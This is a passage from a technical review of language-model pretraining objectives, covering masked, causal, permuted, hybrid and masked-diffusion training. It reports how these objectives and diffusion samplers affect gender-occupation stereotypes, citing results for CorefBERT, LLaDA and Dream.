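|---|---|---|
| QUOREF | 68.6 | 73.0 |
| Six other question-answering tests, average | 75.4 | 77.1 |
| Coreference: GAP | 75.3 | 75.7 |
| Coreference: DPR | 75.4 | 76.4 |
| Coreference: WSC | 61.2 | 64.1 |
| Coreference: Winogender | 68.3 | 70.8 |
| Coreference: PDP | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| GLUE average | 79.6 | 79.6 |

The gains were smaller when training started from the large version of RoBERTa. The QUOREF score rose from 82.1 to 82.8, and two of the five coreference scores did not change.

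MRP accounts for only part of the improvement, because the BERT in the table did not have the extra 33,000 steps. When Ye and colleagues gave BERT extra training without NSP or MRP, its score on QUOREF's development questions rose from 67.3 to 70.6. Hiding repeated nouns without the copying loss gave 70.0, and adding the copying loss gave 72.3, so the copying loss contributed about two of the five points gained. They did not run this comparison on the coreference tests, so MRP's share of the improvement there is unknown.

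### What these tasks might do to stereotypes

NSP can slightly reward a model for using a stereotype. Suppose passage A is about a nurse, and the first pronoun in B is "she" in 80% of real continuations but only 40% of random passages. Seeing "she" then doubles the odds that B is the real continuation. The topic usually shows whether B is the real continuation, so the pronoun helps little. SOP should reward the stereotype even less, because the same pronouns are present whichever passage comes first. NSP training also gives BERT a head that some stereotype tests use to compare possible continuations.

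Training on references could weaken a model's reliance on stereotypes. This is a hypothesis, and no published experiment appears to have tested it. Suppose a text introduces a doctor, mentions "her coat", and later has a hidden pronoun that refers to the doctor. A model that connects the mentions can use "her", while one that doesn't has to fall back on how often doctors are "she" in its training text. If it makes the connection with probability $r$, and doctors are "she" 20% of the time, its average probability for "she" is

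$$P(\text{she}) = r + 0.2\,(1-r)$$

Raising $r$ from 0.6 to 0.8 increases the probability from 68% to 84%. When the text gives no clue to the doctor's gender, there is nothing to connect, so the probability stays at 20%. The model would still contain the association but use it less often. A stereotype test built from single sentences without such clues would not detect the improvement.

CorefBERT is a limited example of this idea because MRP hides only nouns, so it never directly trains the model to connect "the doctor" with "she". Some of what the model learns from nouns may still carry over to pronouns. In one story that Ye and colleagues describe, a nurse named Elena tells a patient that "she" has lost her husband. Asked who lost a husband, BERT named the patient's wife and CorefBERT correctly named Elena. Both candidates are women, so the example doesn't test for gender stereotypes.

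MRP could also make a stereotype more useful for predicting the hidden noun. Suppose a text mentions a doctor and a nurse, and the hidden noun in "the ___ said she was tired" could be either. If texts refer to nurses as "she" 80% of the time and to doctors as "she" 20% of the time, and the two nouns are otherwise equally likely, then "nurse" has an 80% chance of being the right word to copy. The model would then lower its loss by using the stereotype to choose between the nouns.

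Researchers built Winogender to detect gender bias by pairing occupations with male, female and neutral pronouns. But Ye and colleagues report only overall accuracy on it, which does not show whether CorefBERT's training affected bias. A score of about 71% could mean 71% on every kind of sentence, or 86% on sentences that fit a stereotype and 56% on an equal number that don't. A better experiment would compare accuracy on these two groups, both for CorefBERT and for the version that hid repeated nouns without the copying loss. The two models had the same starting point, text and masking scheme, so a difference between them would be due to learning to copy.

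## Predicting the next token, alone or combined with masking

Causal language modelling (CLM), in which a model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, can replace MLM entirely, whereas sentence ordering and mention linking only supplement it. GPT and most other models that write text are trained with CLM. Several recent experiments also produced better encoders by using CLM for part of the training, although it seems poorly suited to encoders, which have to read in both directions.

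### How CLM differs from MLM

The same Transformer can learn from either objective. Under CLM, each layer updates a token's vector using only that token and the ones to its left. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLM}} = -\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the text. This is the same cross-entropy loss as in MLM, but it covers every token after the first.

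| | MLM | CLM |
|---|---|---|
| Context for predicting "she" | The nurse said ___ was tired | The nurse said |
| Predictions in a text of 512 tokens | About 77 at a 15% masking rate, 205 at 40% | 511 |
| Mask symbols in the input | Yes | No |
| Two related words, such as "early" and "worm" | Predicted separately if both are hidden | "Worm" predicted with "early" visible |

CLM therefore gets more predictions from each text, but each one uses less context. In theory, the missing context need not matter much. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn a new task from examples in their input. It derives upper limits on the error after causal and masked training. As the training data grows, the limits for both shrink at the same rate. However, the order of the examples is arbitrary in this setting,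 unlike the order of words in a sentence.

### XLNet's permuted prediction

An early attempt to get the advantages of both objectives came from Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*. Their model predicts tokens one after another, as in CLM, but in a random order. "The nurse said she was tired" has six words and so 720 possible orders. If the order begins "tired", "nurse", "was", "she", the model predicts "she" from the other three words, which lie on both sides of it. The words keep their original positions in the sentence, and only the order of prediction changes. The loss is

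$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XLNet}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\sum_{t>c}\log p_\theta(x_{z_t} \mid x_{z_1}, \ldots, x_{z_{t-1}})$$

Here $z$ is a random order, $z_t$ is the position that comes $t$-th in it, and $c$ is a cut-off explained below.

XLNet has no mask symbol, so it needs another way to mark the position being predicted without revealing the word there. The word must still be available later as context for other predictions. Yang and colleagues therefore gave each token two vectors during pre-training. One contains the word, and the other contains only the token's position and the context seen so far. The second vector is unnecessary after pre-training.

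Under comparable conditions, XLNet outperformed BERT on 20 tasks, but it fell out of use, probably because simpler methods did as well. The same year, RoBERTa's developers showed that MLM could match or exceed XLNet's results with longer training on more text. Random orders also made learning slow, so Yang and colleagues scored only the tokens after the cut-off $c$, which have the most context. This lost much of CLM's advantage in the number of predictions. *A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning* (2019) describes XLNet's training as MLM with a random restriction on which tokens the model can use.

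### A controlled comparison of CLM and MLM

Some of the best models for text retrieval began as CLM-trained text generators, but they are much larger than typical encoders and were trained on more data. To find out whether CLM itself helps, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained 38 models of 210 million, 610 million and 1 billion parameters. At each size, both objectives used the same architecture, and all models were trained on the same English web text in the same order, up to 100 billion tokens. The researchers then did over 15,000 fine-tuning and evaluation runs on 12 datasets, repeating each setting with five random seeds.

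The table compares CLM with MLM at a 40% masking rate.

| Task | 210 million: MLM | CLM | 610 million: MLM | CLM | 1 billion: MLM | CLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts | 84.9 | 82.8 | 87.0 | 83.6 | 88.2 | 82.7 |
| Finding names | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Answering questions | 49.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 42.1 | 70.3 | 44.5 |
| Retrieval | 75.8 | 72.8 | 79.6 | 76.2 | 80.0 | 78.7 |

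MLM was better overall. Its lead in question answering looks very large because of one difficult dataset, ReCoRD, on which the 610-million-parameter models scored 39.9 with MLM and 0.4 with CLM. On SQuAD, MLM scored 77.8 and CLM scored 69.4. CLM did as well as MLM at finding names, which often requires only nearby words. CLM's half-point lead on that task at 610 million parameters depends on the masking rate used for MLM, which scored 92.8 with 20% masking.

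All the models used context from both sides during fine-tuning. Those trained only with CLM had never done so before and had at most 1,000 steps to learn. Part of CLM's deficit may therefore come from this abrupt change.

CLM learned faster at first. After 2,000 of the 42,000 training steps, the 610-million-parameter CLM model scored 73.6 on classification and 47.8 on retrieval, compared with 68.2 and 30.6 for MLM. MLM was ahead by step 10,000 on classification and by step 20,000 on retrieval.

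The number of predictions could explain most of CLM's early lead. At a 40% masking rate, MLM needs 5,000 steps to make as many predictions as CLM makes in 2,000. After 5,000 steps, the MLM model scored 72.5 on classification and 54.5 on retrieval, compared with 73.6 and 47.8 for CLM after 2,000. Per prediction, CLM learned barely faster than MLM on classification and no faster on retrieval.

The CLM models were also less sensitive to the learning rate during fine-tuning, so a developer would need fewer trial runs to find a good one.

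### CLM first, then MLM

Models learn quickly with CLM but perform better at the end of training with MLM, so Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried using the two in sequence. They divided a fixed number of training steps between the objectives in five ways, always with CLM first. The table shows the results for models with 610 million parameters trained for 42,000 steps in total.

| Share of steps with CLM | Classifying texts | Finding names | Answering questions | Retrieval |
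|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| 25% | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |
| 50% | 87.6 | 92.9 | 59.5 | 79.7 |
| 75% | 87.1 | 92.9 | 61.4 | 79.8 |
| 100% | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |

The 25% split beat MLM alone on all four kinds of task at equal compute. The 50% split did worse than MLM on all three question-answering datasets, so more CLM is not always better. The 25% split raised the retrieval score from 69.9 to 74.9 when training lasted only 12,000 steps in total, but the difference was at most 0.3 points with 22,000 or 42,000 steps. For retrieval, at least, CLM seems to help mainly by speeding up early learning.

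The combination's lead is also partly due to comparing it with MLM at a 40% masking rate. MLM alone did better at 20% on the first three kinds of task. Against the 20% model, the 25% split's lead falls from 0.9 points to 0.3 on classification, from 0.9 to 0.3 on names, and from 5.0 to 2.8 on question answering. A lower masking rate might have helped the combined model too, but Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ran the splits only at 40%. They also did only one pre-training run per setting, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

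In another experiment, a finished CLM model and a finished MLM model received the same additional MLM training. After 22,000 more steps, the model that started with CLM was ahead on classification (88.4 against 87.5) and recognizing names (92.7 against 92.1), about level on retrieval, and slightly behind on question answering (66.6 against 67.7). This is useful because developers can download a trained text generator and pay only for the MLM phase.

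### A temporary switch to CLM

CLM can help even when the starting model is an encoder. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) adapted ModernBERT and its French counterpart, ModernCamemBERT, to medical text.

1. Restrict the encoder to left-hand context and train it with CLM on 10 to 50 billion tokens of mostly medical text.
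2. Restore context from both sides and train with MLM on a tenth as many tokens, masking 15% of them and gradually lowering the learning rate.

The baseline used the same text and schedule but trained with MLM in both phases, masking 30% of tokens in the long phase. The table gives average F1 scores on 8 French and 11 English medical tasks.

| Model | CLM or MLM tokens in the long phase | MLM throughout | CLM detour |
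|---|---|---|---|
| French, 150 million parameters | 10 billion | 58.9 | 61.6 |
| French, 350 million | 25 billion | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| English, 150 million | 10 billion | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| English, 150 million | 50 billion | 77.7 | 78.0 |
| English, 350 million | 50 billion | 77.9 | 78.7 |

Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute the larger gains in French to the starting models. ModernBERT's training data probably already included medical papers, while ModernCamemBERT was trained on general web text and had more room to improve.

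To find out what the detour changed, they compared the vectors of the two finished French models layer by layer. Their measure of difference, $d$, is 0 when two sets of vectors have the same structure and 1 when they have no linear relationship. Two models can also differ just because of random choices in training, so the researchers trained a second MLM baseline with a different random seed and calculated

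$$r_\ell = \frac{d(\text{CLM}_\ell,\ \text{MLM}_\ell)}{d(\text{MLM}'_\ell,\ \text{MLM}_\ell)}$$

for each layer $\ell$, where $\text{MLM}'$ is the second baseline. A ratio of 1 means that the detour changed the layer no more than a new seed did. In layers 0 to 7, the lowest third of the network, the ratios ranged from 5 to 44. In the higher layers they were close to 1. The overall difference between the models barely shrank when Touchent and de la Clergerie extended the final MLM phase until it was about as long as the CLM phase.

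They then repeated the detour with some layers frozen, meaning that training could not change their weights.

| Frozen layers | When | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.6 |
| 0–7 | CLM phase | 59.3 |
| 8–14 | CLM phase | 61.2 |
| 0–7 | Final MLM phase | 61.2 |

Freezing the low layers during causal language modeling (CLM) removed most of the benefit, leaving a score not significantly different from the baseline's 58.9. Freezing the middle layers had little effect. CLM training therefore seems to help by changing the low layers.

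Touchent and de la Clergerie propose that CLM changes these layers more because it scores a prediction at every position, and that the final MLM phase, which scores only 15% of positions, is too weak to undo the change. They tried the reverse on Gemma-3, a small text generator, training it with MLM and then CLM again. The MLM phase left a difference of 26%, compared with 67% for the larger French encoder. This fits their explanation, but the two models also differ in family and language.

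CLM changes both the context available for each prediction and the number of predictions, and these experiments don't separate the two effects. Training the encoder with ELECTRA's all-tokens MLM would separate them, because it predicts the token at every position using context on both sides. The freezing experiment also lacks a control in which layers 0 to 7 are frozen in the MLM baseline. If freezing them hurt the baseline just as much, the low layers might be where a model learns medical vocabulary under any objective.

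The benefit depends on more than the low layers. In classifying clinical cases, the detour model scored 7.1 points higher than the baseline. Copying its low layers into the baseline lowered the baseline's score by 0.9 points, while copying its middle layers raised it by 2.5. The higher layers probably adapted to the changed lower ones during training, so neither group works as well without the other.

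### Using both objectives throughout training

The schedules above use one objective at a time, but Charpentier and Samuel (2024), in *GPT or BERT*, trained a single model, GPT-BERT, on both at once. The two objectives are hard to combine because BERT predicts a masked token from the vector at that token's position, while CLM predicts each token from the vector at the previous position.

Charpentier and Samuel removed this mismatch by moving MLM's predictions one place to the left. In "The nurse ___ she was tired", the vector for "nurse" has to predict "said", as it would in CLM, but under MLM it can also draw on "she was tired". The training data contains separate copies of the text for the two objectives, which share the same weights and head. The finished model can run as an ordinary text generator or as a masked language model.

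They developed GPT-BERT for the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, which limited training to 10 million or 100 million words. The hybrid outperformed versions trained with CLM or MLM alone, and the final model used one part CLM to 15 parts MLM. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), GPT-BERT won both text-only tracks, with average scores of 70.4 on 10 million words and 75.7 on 100 million. Those scores also reflect changes to the architecture, so the comparison with single-objective versions is better evidence for the hybrid objective. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) calls GPT-BERT a key innovation of the contest and describes later models that combine it with adaptive masking.

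*AntLM* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), another entry in the 10-million-word track, alternates between the objectives instead. An encoder trained for six passes over the text with CLM, then 60 with MLM and six more with CLM, had an average score of 66.0, compared with 63.8 for the MLM baseline. A text generator trained for four passes with CLM, then 16 with MLM and four more with CLM, scored 62.1, one point more than with CLM alone.

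The encoder's gain may be smaller than the headline figure. In a separate test of grammar and world knowledge, the encoder averaged 65.0 after 72 passes of MLM alone and 66.0 with the alternating schedule. After 24 passes, the text generator did better on grammar with CLM alone (68.1, versus 56.9 with MLM alone) but better on world knowledge with MLM alone (58.3, versus 50.4 with CLM alone).

AntLM did worse when it switched objectives more often. The text generator's average on the same tests fell from 60.4 with three phases to 57.6 with 15. Yu and colleagues suggest that short phases don't leave enough time to learn each task. GPT-BERT mixes the objectives throughout training without this problem, perhaps because each vector predicts the next token under both objectives. AntLM has to change which token each vector predicts at every switch.

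### When switching does not close the gap

Switching objectives does not always work. Touchent and de la Clergerie cite a counterexample from *Seq vs Seq*, which trained pairs of Ettin models on up to 1.7 trillion tokens, one model in each pair with MLM and the other with CLM. It then continued training each model on the opposite objective. After 50 billion more tokens, the switched models still had not caught up with models trained on their new objective from the start.

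Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used about the same amount of additional MLM training, 52 billion tokens, and their CLM model did catch up on most tasks. However, it had trained on only 100 billion tokens before the switch, so the MLM phase was half as long as its earlier training, compared with about 3% for Ettin. When they limited the additional training to 2,000 steps, about 5% of the original training, their former CLM model also lagged behind, by 1.7 points on classification and 15.7 on question answering.

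The length of the second phase relative to the first may therefore decide the outcome. A model that has trained for longer may be harder to change, and the model it is compared with has also had longer to improve. The medical detour differs because ModernBERT and ModernCamemBERT had already learned to use context from both sides, so a short return to MLM only had to restore that ability. These explanations fit the results, but testing them would require switching the same model to MLM after different amounts of CLM and varying the length of the MLM phase.

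### Stereotypes under one-sided context

The effect of CLM on stereotypes can be partly inferred from its loss. In the sentence "The nurse said she had lost her bag", a CLM model always predicts "she" before it sees "her", so on every pass over the text "nurse" is its only clue to the pronoun. When it later predicts "her", it can use "she" instead.

MLM leaves "nurse" as the only clue less often than CLM does, because masking has to hide both pronouns. At a masking rate of 15%, with every selected token replaced by a mask symbol, both pronouns are hidden and "nurse" is visible on about 2% of passes. The model predicts two pronouns on each of those passes, for an average of 0.04 such predictions per pass. But MLM also makes fewer predictions overall, so it is fairer to compare equal numbers of predictions. By that measure, CLM rewards using the occupation to guess the pronoun about four times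 as often as MLM does.

MLM also rewards the association in the other direction, when "nurse" is hidden and a pronoun is visible. CLM does so only when the pronoun comes first, as in "She worked as a nurse", because the model predicts each word from the words before it. CLM may therefore strengthen whichever association follows the word order, without changing the total reward much.

If a model trains with CLM and then MLM, the order could also matter. The changes that Touchent and de la Clergerie found in the low layers remained after training returned to MLM, and associations learned during a CLM phase might remain too. They measured how much the vectors changed, but not whether the change involved gender or occupation.

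Models that combine the objectives could also help researchers separate a model's bias from the effect of how they measure it. Many stereotype tests compare sentence scores, which a model can calculate from left to right or as pseudo-log-likelihoods. Yu and colleagues changed the scoring method whenever AntLM changed objectives, and its grammar and knowledge scores jumped at those points. With GPT-BERT, researchers could apply both methods to the same weights, so any difference in the stereotype score would come from the scoring method.

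## Masked diffusion: training at every masking rate and generating text

Unlike CLM, MLM at a fixed masking rate does not train a model to generate text. A model trained only on texts with 15% of their tokens masked has never had to predict tokens in a fully masked text. Masked diffusion adds this training by varying the masking rate from almost no tokens to all of them. The resulting model can generate text and, like BERT, uses context from both directions. Two such models, LLaDA and Dream, generate stories with clear gender stereotypes, and part of the stereotyping comes from the procedure that picks the words rather than from the model.

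### A mixture of MLM losses

One training step works like this:

1. Draw a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1.
2. Give each token a chance $t$ of disappearing behind the mask symbol.
3. Have the model predict all the hidden tokens from the visible ones.
4. Add up the losses on the hidden tokens, divide the sum by $t$, and adjust the weights.

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, write the loss as

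$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in M_t} -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid \tilde{x}_t)\right]$$

where $M_t$ is the set of positions hidden at rate $t$, $\tilde{x}_t$ is the masked text, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ is an average over masking rates and random choices of tokens.

Dividing by $t$ evens out the masking rates. In a text of 512 tokens, a rate of 10% hides about 51 tokens and each counts ten times. A rate of 90% hides about 461, and each counts 1.1 times. The total weight is about 512 in both cases, so

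$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} \approx n\int_0^1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}(t)\,dt$$

where $n$ is the length of the text and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}(t)$ is the ordinary MLM loss at masking rate $t$, without the 80/10/10 rule. Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, derived this result in a more general form, in which some masking rates can come up more often than others and the weights compensate.

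The weighting makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the whole text, so it can be used to train a text generator. MLM at a single rate does not provide this bound. The weighted loss also equals the average loss from predicting the tokens one at a time in a random order, which is XLNet's objective without the cut-off.

That makes it easy to estimate how much training rewards a stereotype. In "The nurse said she had lost her bag", the words "nurse", "she" and "her" can come in six equally likely orders. In one of them, "she" comes after "nurse" and before "her", so the model has to guess the first pronoun with the occupation as its main clue. This case gets about 17% of the weight on "she", compared with 13% under MLM at a 15% masking rate and 24% at 40%. In theory, masked diffusion therefore rewards the association about as much as ordinary masking does. Nobody seems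 to have checked this by training both ways on the same text and measuring bias.

### What it does to an encoder

Sahoo and colleagues trained a BERT-style encoder with MLM on 37 billion tokens, then with masked diffusion on another 327 million, less than 1% of the original amount. The upper limit on its perplexity fell from 78 to 35, making it a much better model of whole texts. Its GLUE score went from 81.6 to 82.1, while a left-to-right version of the encoder scored 74.9. The switch to diffusion did not visibly hurt the encoder, though there was no control with the same extra training under MLM.

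*Masked Diffusion Language Models with Frequency-Informed Training* (Kosmopoulou, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained with masked diffusion from the start. The model, an entry in the 2025 BabyLM Challenge, has 127 million parameters and was trained for ten passes over 100 million words. The table compares it with the challenge's strongest baseline, a version of GPT-BERT.

| Test | GPT-BERT baseline | Masked diffusion |
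|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 80.5 | 76.9 |
| World knowledge (EWoK) | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Properties of concepts (COMPS) | 59.7 | 56.4 |
| Seven fine-tuning tasks, average | 70.9 | 71.9 |

The diffusion model did worse on the tests without fine-tuning and slightly better after it, mostly because of small datasets such as RTE. The first three rows use pseudo-log-likelihood, which hides one token at a time. Kosmopoulou and colleagues call this "myopic" for a diffusion model because it tests only the last step of generation, when a single blank remains. The same criticism applies to stereotype tests that use this score.

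Their smaller experiments suggest that the theoretically correct weights don't always work best. With a schedule that mixed low and high masking rates, they got 68.1% on BLiMP using the full weights and 78.3% after removing the part that depends on the schedule, with one run each. A schedule with an average masking rate of 36% also beat one with an average of 50%, by 79.1% to 77.9% over five runs. They credit the focus on lower rates, but that explanation is a little odd because Sahoo and colleagues proved that with the full weights, the expected loss is the same under any schedule that covers all the rates. The difference might instead come from less noise in the individual training steps.

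### Masked diffusion against left-to-right training

In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (March 2026), Vicentino trained one model with each objective on the same 50 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model trained for 20,000 steps, or about six and a half passes over the text. The diffusion model processed 48,343 tokens per second and the CLM model 50,620, so a training step takes almost the same time with either objective.

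The CLM model learned faster but then began to overfit. Its loss on unseen stories was lowest at step 14,000 and then rose. The diffusion model was still improving at the end of training. Constantly changing masks may act as a kind of extra data, but the diffusion model also had 32% more parameters, and each model was trained only once. The two losses measure different things, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

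The generated stories differed more. Of 1,000 samples from the CLM model, 99.8% began with "Once", and only 3.3% had a five-word opening that no other sample shared. In the diffusion model's samples, 93.4% had a unique five-word opening, but the stories contained more grammatical mistakes. Vicentino attributes the variety to the order of writing. However, the generation settings also differed, and only the diffusion model had a repetition penalty. The experiment did not measure variety in characters, and variety in openings is weak evidence of it.

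Masked diffusion takes a similar amount of computation per step but much more overall. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models and found that masked diffusion needed 17.8 times as much computation as CLM to reach the same loss. Part of this gap came from the usual score for diffusion models, the upper limit described above, which averages over random orders that the model never uses when generating text. Scoring the same models in the order they do use reduced the gap to 12.8 times. The gap shrank further as generation came closer to left-to-right order. It fell to 7.8 times when the models wrote blocks of 32 tokens from left to right, with separate networks for finished and unfinished text, and to 3.0 times with blocks of four.

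### LLaDA and Dream

Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, from scratch with masked diffusion on 2.3 trillion tokens. In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead built Dream from the weights of Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model, and continued training with masked diffusion on 580 billion tokens. Dream still predicts each token from the vector one place to the left, as Qwen2.5 and GPT-BERT do. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a successor to LLaDA with better average results than both LLaDA and Dream.

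To write, a diffusion model starts with the prompt followed by a row of mask symbols, sometimes called the canvas.

1. The model gives every token a probability at every masked position.
2. The sampler, the procedure that turns probabilities into text, draws a token for each of those positions.
3. It keeps some of the drawn tokens and turns the others back into masks.
4. It repeats these steps until no masks remain.

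Ordinary BERT can do this only when much of the surrounding text is visible. In *BERT Is Already a Denoiser*, Amador Díaz López (2026) found that BERT restored 61.0% of missing tokens when 15% were masked, 37.5% at 45% and 24.4% at 60%, and began to repeat itself when almost everything was masked. Training at high masking rates makes it possible to generate text from a fully masked sequence.

Step 3 needs a rule for deciding which tokens to keep. Nie and colleagues point out that in theory the choice should be random. By default, LLaDA instead keeps the drawn tokens to which the model gave the highest probability, because this produces better text, but it also changes who the text is about.

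### Reading a model's belief about a character

Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, wanted to separate what the model has learned from what the sampler adds. They gave LLaDA and Dream a prompt such as "Write a short story (about 80 words) about a manager", followed by a blank canvas, and ran the model once. This gives a probability for every token at every position before the sampler has chosen anything. They then found the position near the start of the story where a gendered pronoun was most likely, and calculated

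$$b = \frac{p(\text{female pronouns})}{p(\text{female pronouns}) + p(\text{male pronouns})}$$

They call $b$ the model's belief that the main character is a woman. For LLaDA's manager it was 66%.

The probabilities a model gives on a blank canvas might have little to do with the stories it would write. To check, the researchers generated 120 stories for each of 60 occupations, one token per step, at a temperature of 1 and without favouring probable draws. This method is slow, but it samples faithfully if the model's probabilities are consistent. They compared the stories with a second version of the belief, which adds up the probabilities of female and male pronouns over every position on the canvas. Its predictions of the female share of gendered pronouns had a rank correlation with the actual share of 0.97 for LLaDA and 0.95 for Dream, and were about 2.6 points too high on average. Computing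 this version takes one pass through the network, while generating 120 stories takes 11,520. The check supports $b$ itself only indirectly, because the two versions can differ when stories about one gender use more pronouns.

### How the sampler distorts it

Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.4 at some position. If the sampler draws "he", the token scores 0.6 and has a good chance of staying. If it draws "she", the token scores 0.4, so the sampler is more likely to mask it again and redraw at the next step. Remasking therefore adds to the advantage "he" already had in the draw.

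Che and colleagues call such rules "peeking", because the decision to keep a position depends on which token came up there. They proved that, if the probabilities at that position stay the same while the rest of the text fills in,

$$\frac{P(\text{he})}{P(\text{she})} = \frac{q(\text{he})}{q(\text{she})} \times \Gamma$$

where $q$ is the probability of drawing each word, $P$ is the probability that it ends up in the text, and $\Gamma$ is at least 1 when "he" is the likelier word. They estimated $\Gamma$ at about 2.3 for LLaDA, which turns a 40% chance of "she" into 22%. For Dream, with an optional peeking rule, it was about 50, though with a wide margin of error.

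One line of code can prevent peeking. It applies a "blind" rule that ranks each position by the probability of its most likely token, whether or not that token was drawn. In one real step, a position where LLaDA had drawn "She" ranked 25th out of 28 under the default rule and third under the blind one.

### Sixty occupations

The main experiment used the 60 occupations from Winogender and three kinds of prompt: a short story, a day in someone's life and a brief fictional biography. Che and colleagues generated 20 stories with each sampler for each of the 180 prompts. Another language model labelled the main character's gender. It was right on 98.5% of the 200 stories that people also labelled.

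They summarized each sampler with a line relating the share of women in the stories, $s$, to the belief:

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{b}{1-b}$$

A faithful sampler has a slope $\beta$ of 1 and an intercept $\alpha$ of 0. A slope above 1 exaggerates whichever gender the model already favours, and a negative intercept shifts all occupations towards men. LLaDA's default had a slope of 1.80, and Dream's peeking rule had a slope of 2.97. The table converts LLaDA's fitted lines into percentages.

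| Sampler for LLaDA | Slope | Women if the belief is 20% | If it is 50% | If it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (peeking) | 1.80 | 4% | 31% | 85% |
| Blind | 1.53 | 5% | 30% | 78% |
| Random order | 1.49 | 10% | 48% | 88% |

Peeking explains only about a third of the excess slope in either model. The blind rule still had slopes of 1.53 and 2.33, mainly because the experiment used a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds in each draw. At a temperature of 1, with one token per step, the blind rule's slopes were 1.01 and 1.11. Users can't just raise the temperature, though, because the slope for LLaDA's default stayed above 1.4 at a temperature of 1.3, and the blind rule, which did become faithful, produced barely readable text with stray Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters.

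For the manager, the model assigned a 66% probability to a woman, but the default sampler produced one in only 21% of stories. Exaggerating the majority should have pushed the share of women above 66%, and even with the general shift towards men, the fitted line predicts about 60%. Something must have lowered the model's probability of a woman before the pronoun appeared.

The order of writing probably causes the drift towards men. When the sampler fills in the most confident positions first, the early words tend to suit a man, which shifts the model's guess about the pronoun the same way. Che and colleagues tested this by saving half-written LLaDA stories just before the first gendered word and finishing them all in random order. For prompts where the model's original belief about gender was close to even, 69% of the characters became men if the beginning had been written in confident-first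 order, and 49% if it had been written in random order. Filling in more tokens per step strengthened the drift. For the same kind of prompt, the share of men under LLaDA's default rose from 55% with one token per step to 80% with four. Dream drifted towards men in every order, including random order, so the order of writing explains its drift less fully.

### The part that comes from training

The sampler exaggerated stereotypes about gender and occupation that the models had already learned in training. Before sampling, the models' predictions followed the share of women in each occupation in US labour statistics, with rank correlations of 0.80 for LLaDA and 0.76 for Dream.

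It is unknown how much of that association comes from masked diffusion. Both models had been further trained to follow instructions, and Dream was initialized with weights from a CLM model, so its stereotypes may predate its diffusion training. A useful experiment would measure the same association in models trained on identical text with either masked diffusion or MLM at a high fixed masking rate.

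Other tests in the study show that the balance between the two sources varies. On 250 opinion-survey questions, at a temperature of 1, the peeking rules gave the same answer at least 90% of the time on 14% to 16% of questions where the model had given no answer a probability above 70%. The blind rules did so on 2% to 3%. With the pronoun "xe", however, the sampler added little to the error. For people who had declared "xe", LLaDA used the wrong pronoun about 95% of the time, and the model's own probabilities had predicted 96%.

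### Choosing the pronoun first

Che and colleagues' remedy, Fork-First Sampling, chooses the character's gender before generating any other text. It computes the model's gender probabilities from the fully masked text, draws a gender using either those probabilities or a chosen target such as 50/50, and places "she" or "he" at the early position where a subject pronoun is most likely. The probability of "they" stays as the model predicted it. The usual sampler then fills in the rest of the story around that pronoun. The extra pass adds about 2% to the computation per story.

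| Method for LLaDA | Slope | Distance from 50% women | Change in fluency (1–5 scale) | Stories that treat the gender as unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.80 | 11.6 points | – | 0.3% |
| Blind rule | 1.53 | 8.7 points | −0.59 | 0.6% |
| Gender stated in the prompt, 50/50 | 0.01 | 0.4 points | −0.55 | 3.4% |
| Fork-First, following the belief | 1.04 | – | +0.45 | 0.3% |
| Fork-First, 50/50 | 0.03 | 0.6 points | +0.42 | 0.3% |

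With a 50/50 target, the ideal slope is 0, because the character's gender should no longer depend on the occupation. Stating the gender in the prompt also removed this dependence, but gender sometimes became the focus of the story. For example, LLaDA repeated "She was a woman mechanic" several times when the prompt specified a female mechanic. With Fork-First Sampling, 99% of LLaDA's characters and 98% of Dream's matched the gender of the planted pronoun.

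The method needs a choice that a single known token can express, so it does not cover names, which can reveal gender or ethnicity over several tokens. The occupation experiments used only English prompts and treated gender mostly as binary. Following the model's own probabilities faithfully reproduces its stereotypes at their original strength. A 50/50 target is a decision about what the text should look like, and someone could just as easily set it to 90/10. Neither mode changes the model's weights. Female managers may appear more often in the text and still be portrayed stereotypically, and an encoder fine-tuned from the same weights to sort job applications would gain nothing, since it never runs the sampler.

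## Measuring bias in models trained on different tasks

Researchers can measure bias in LLaDA and Dream by counting the women in the stories these models generate. BERT and similar encoders don't generate text, so researchers usually measure their stereotypes by checking which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability. Most of these tests assume that the model can predict hidden words. This complicates comparisons between objectives, because some encoders have no head for predicting words and others have to score sentences differently.

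### StereoSet

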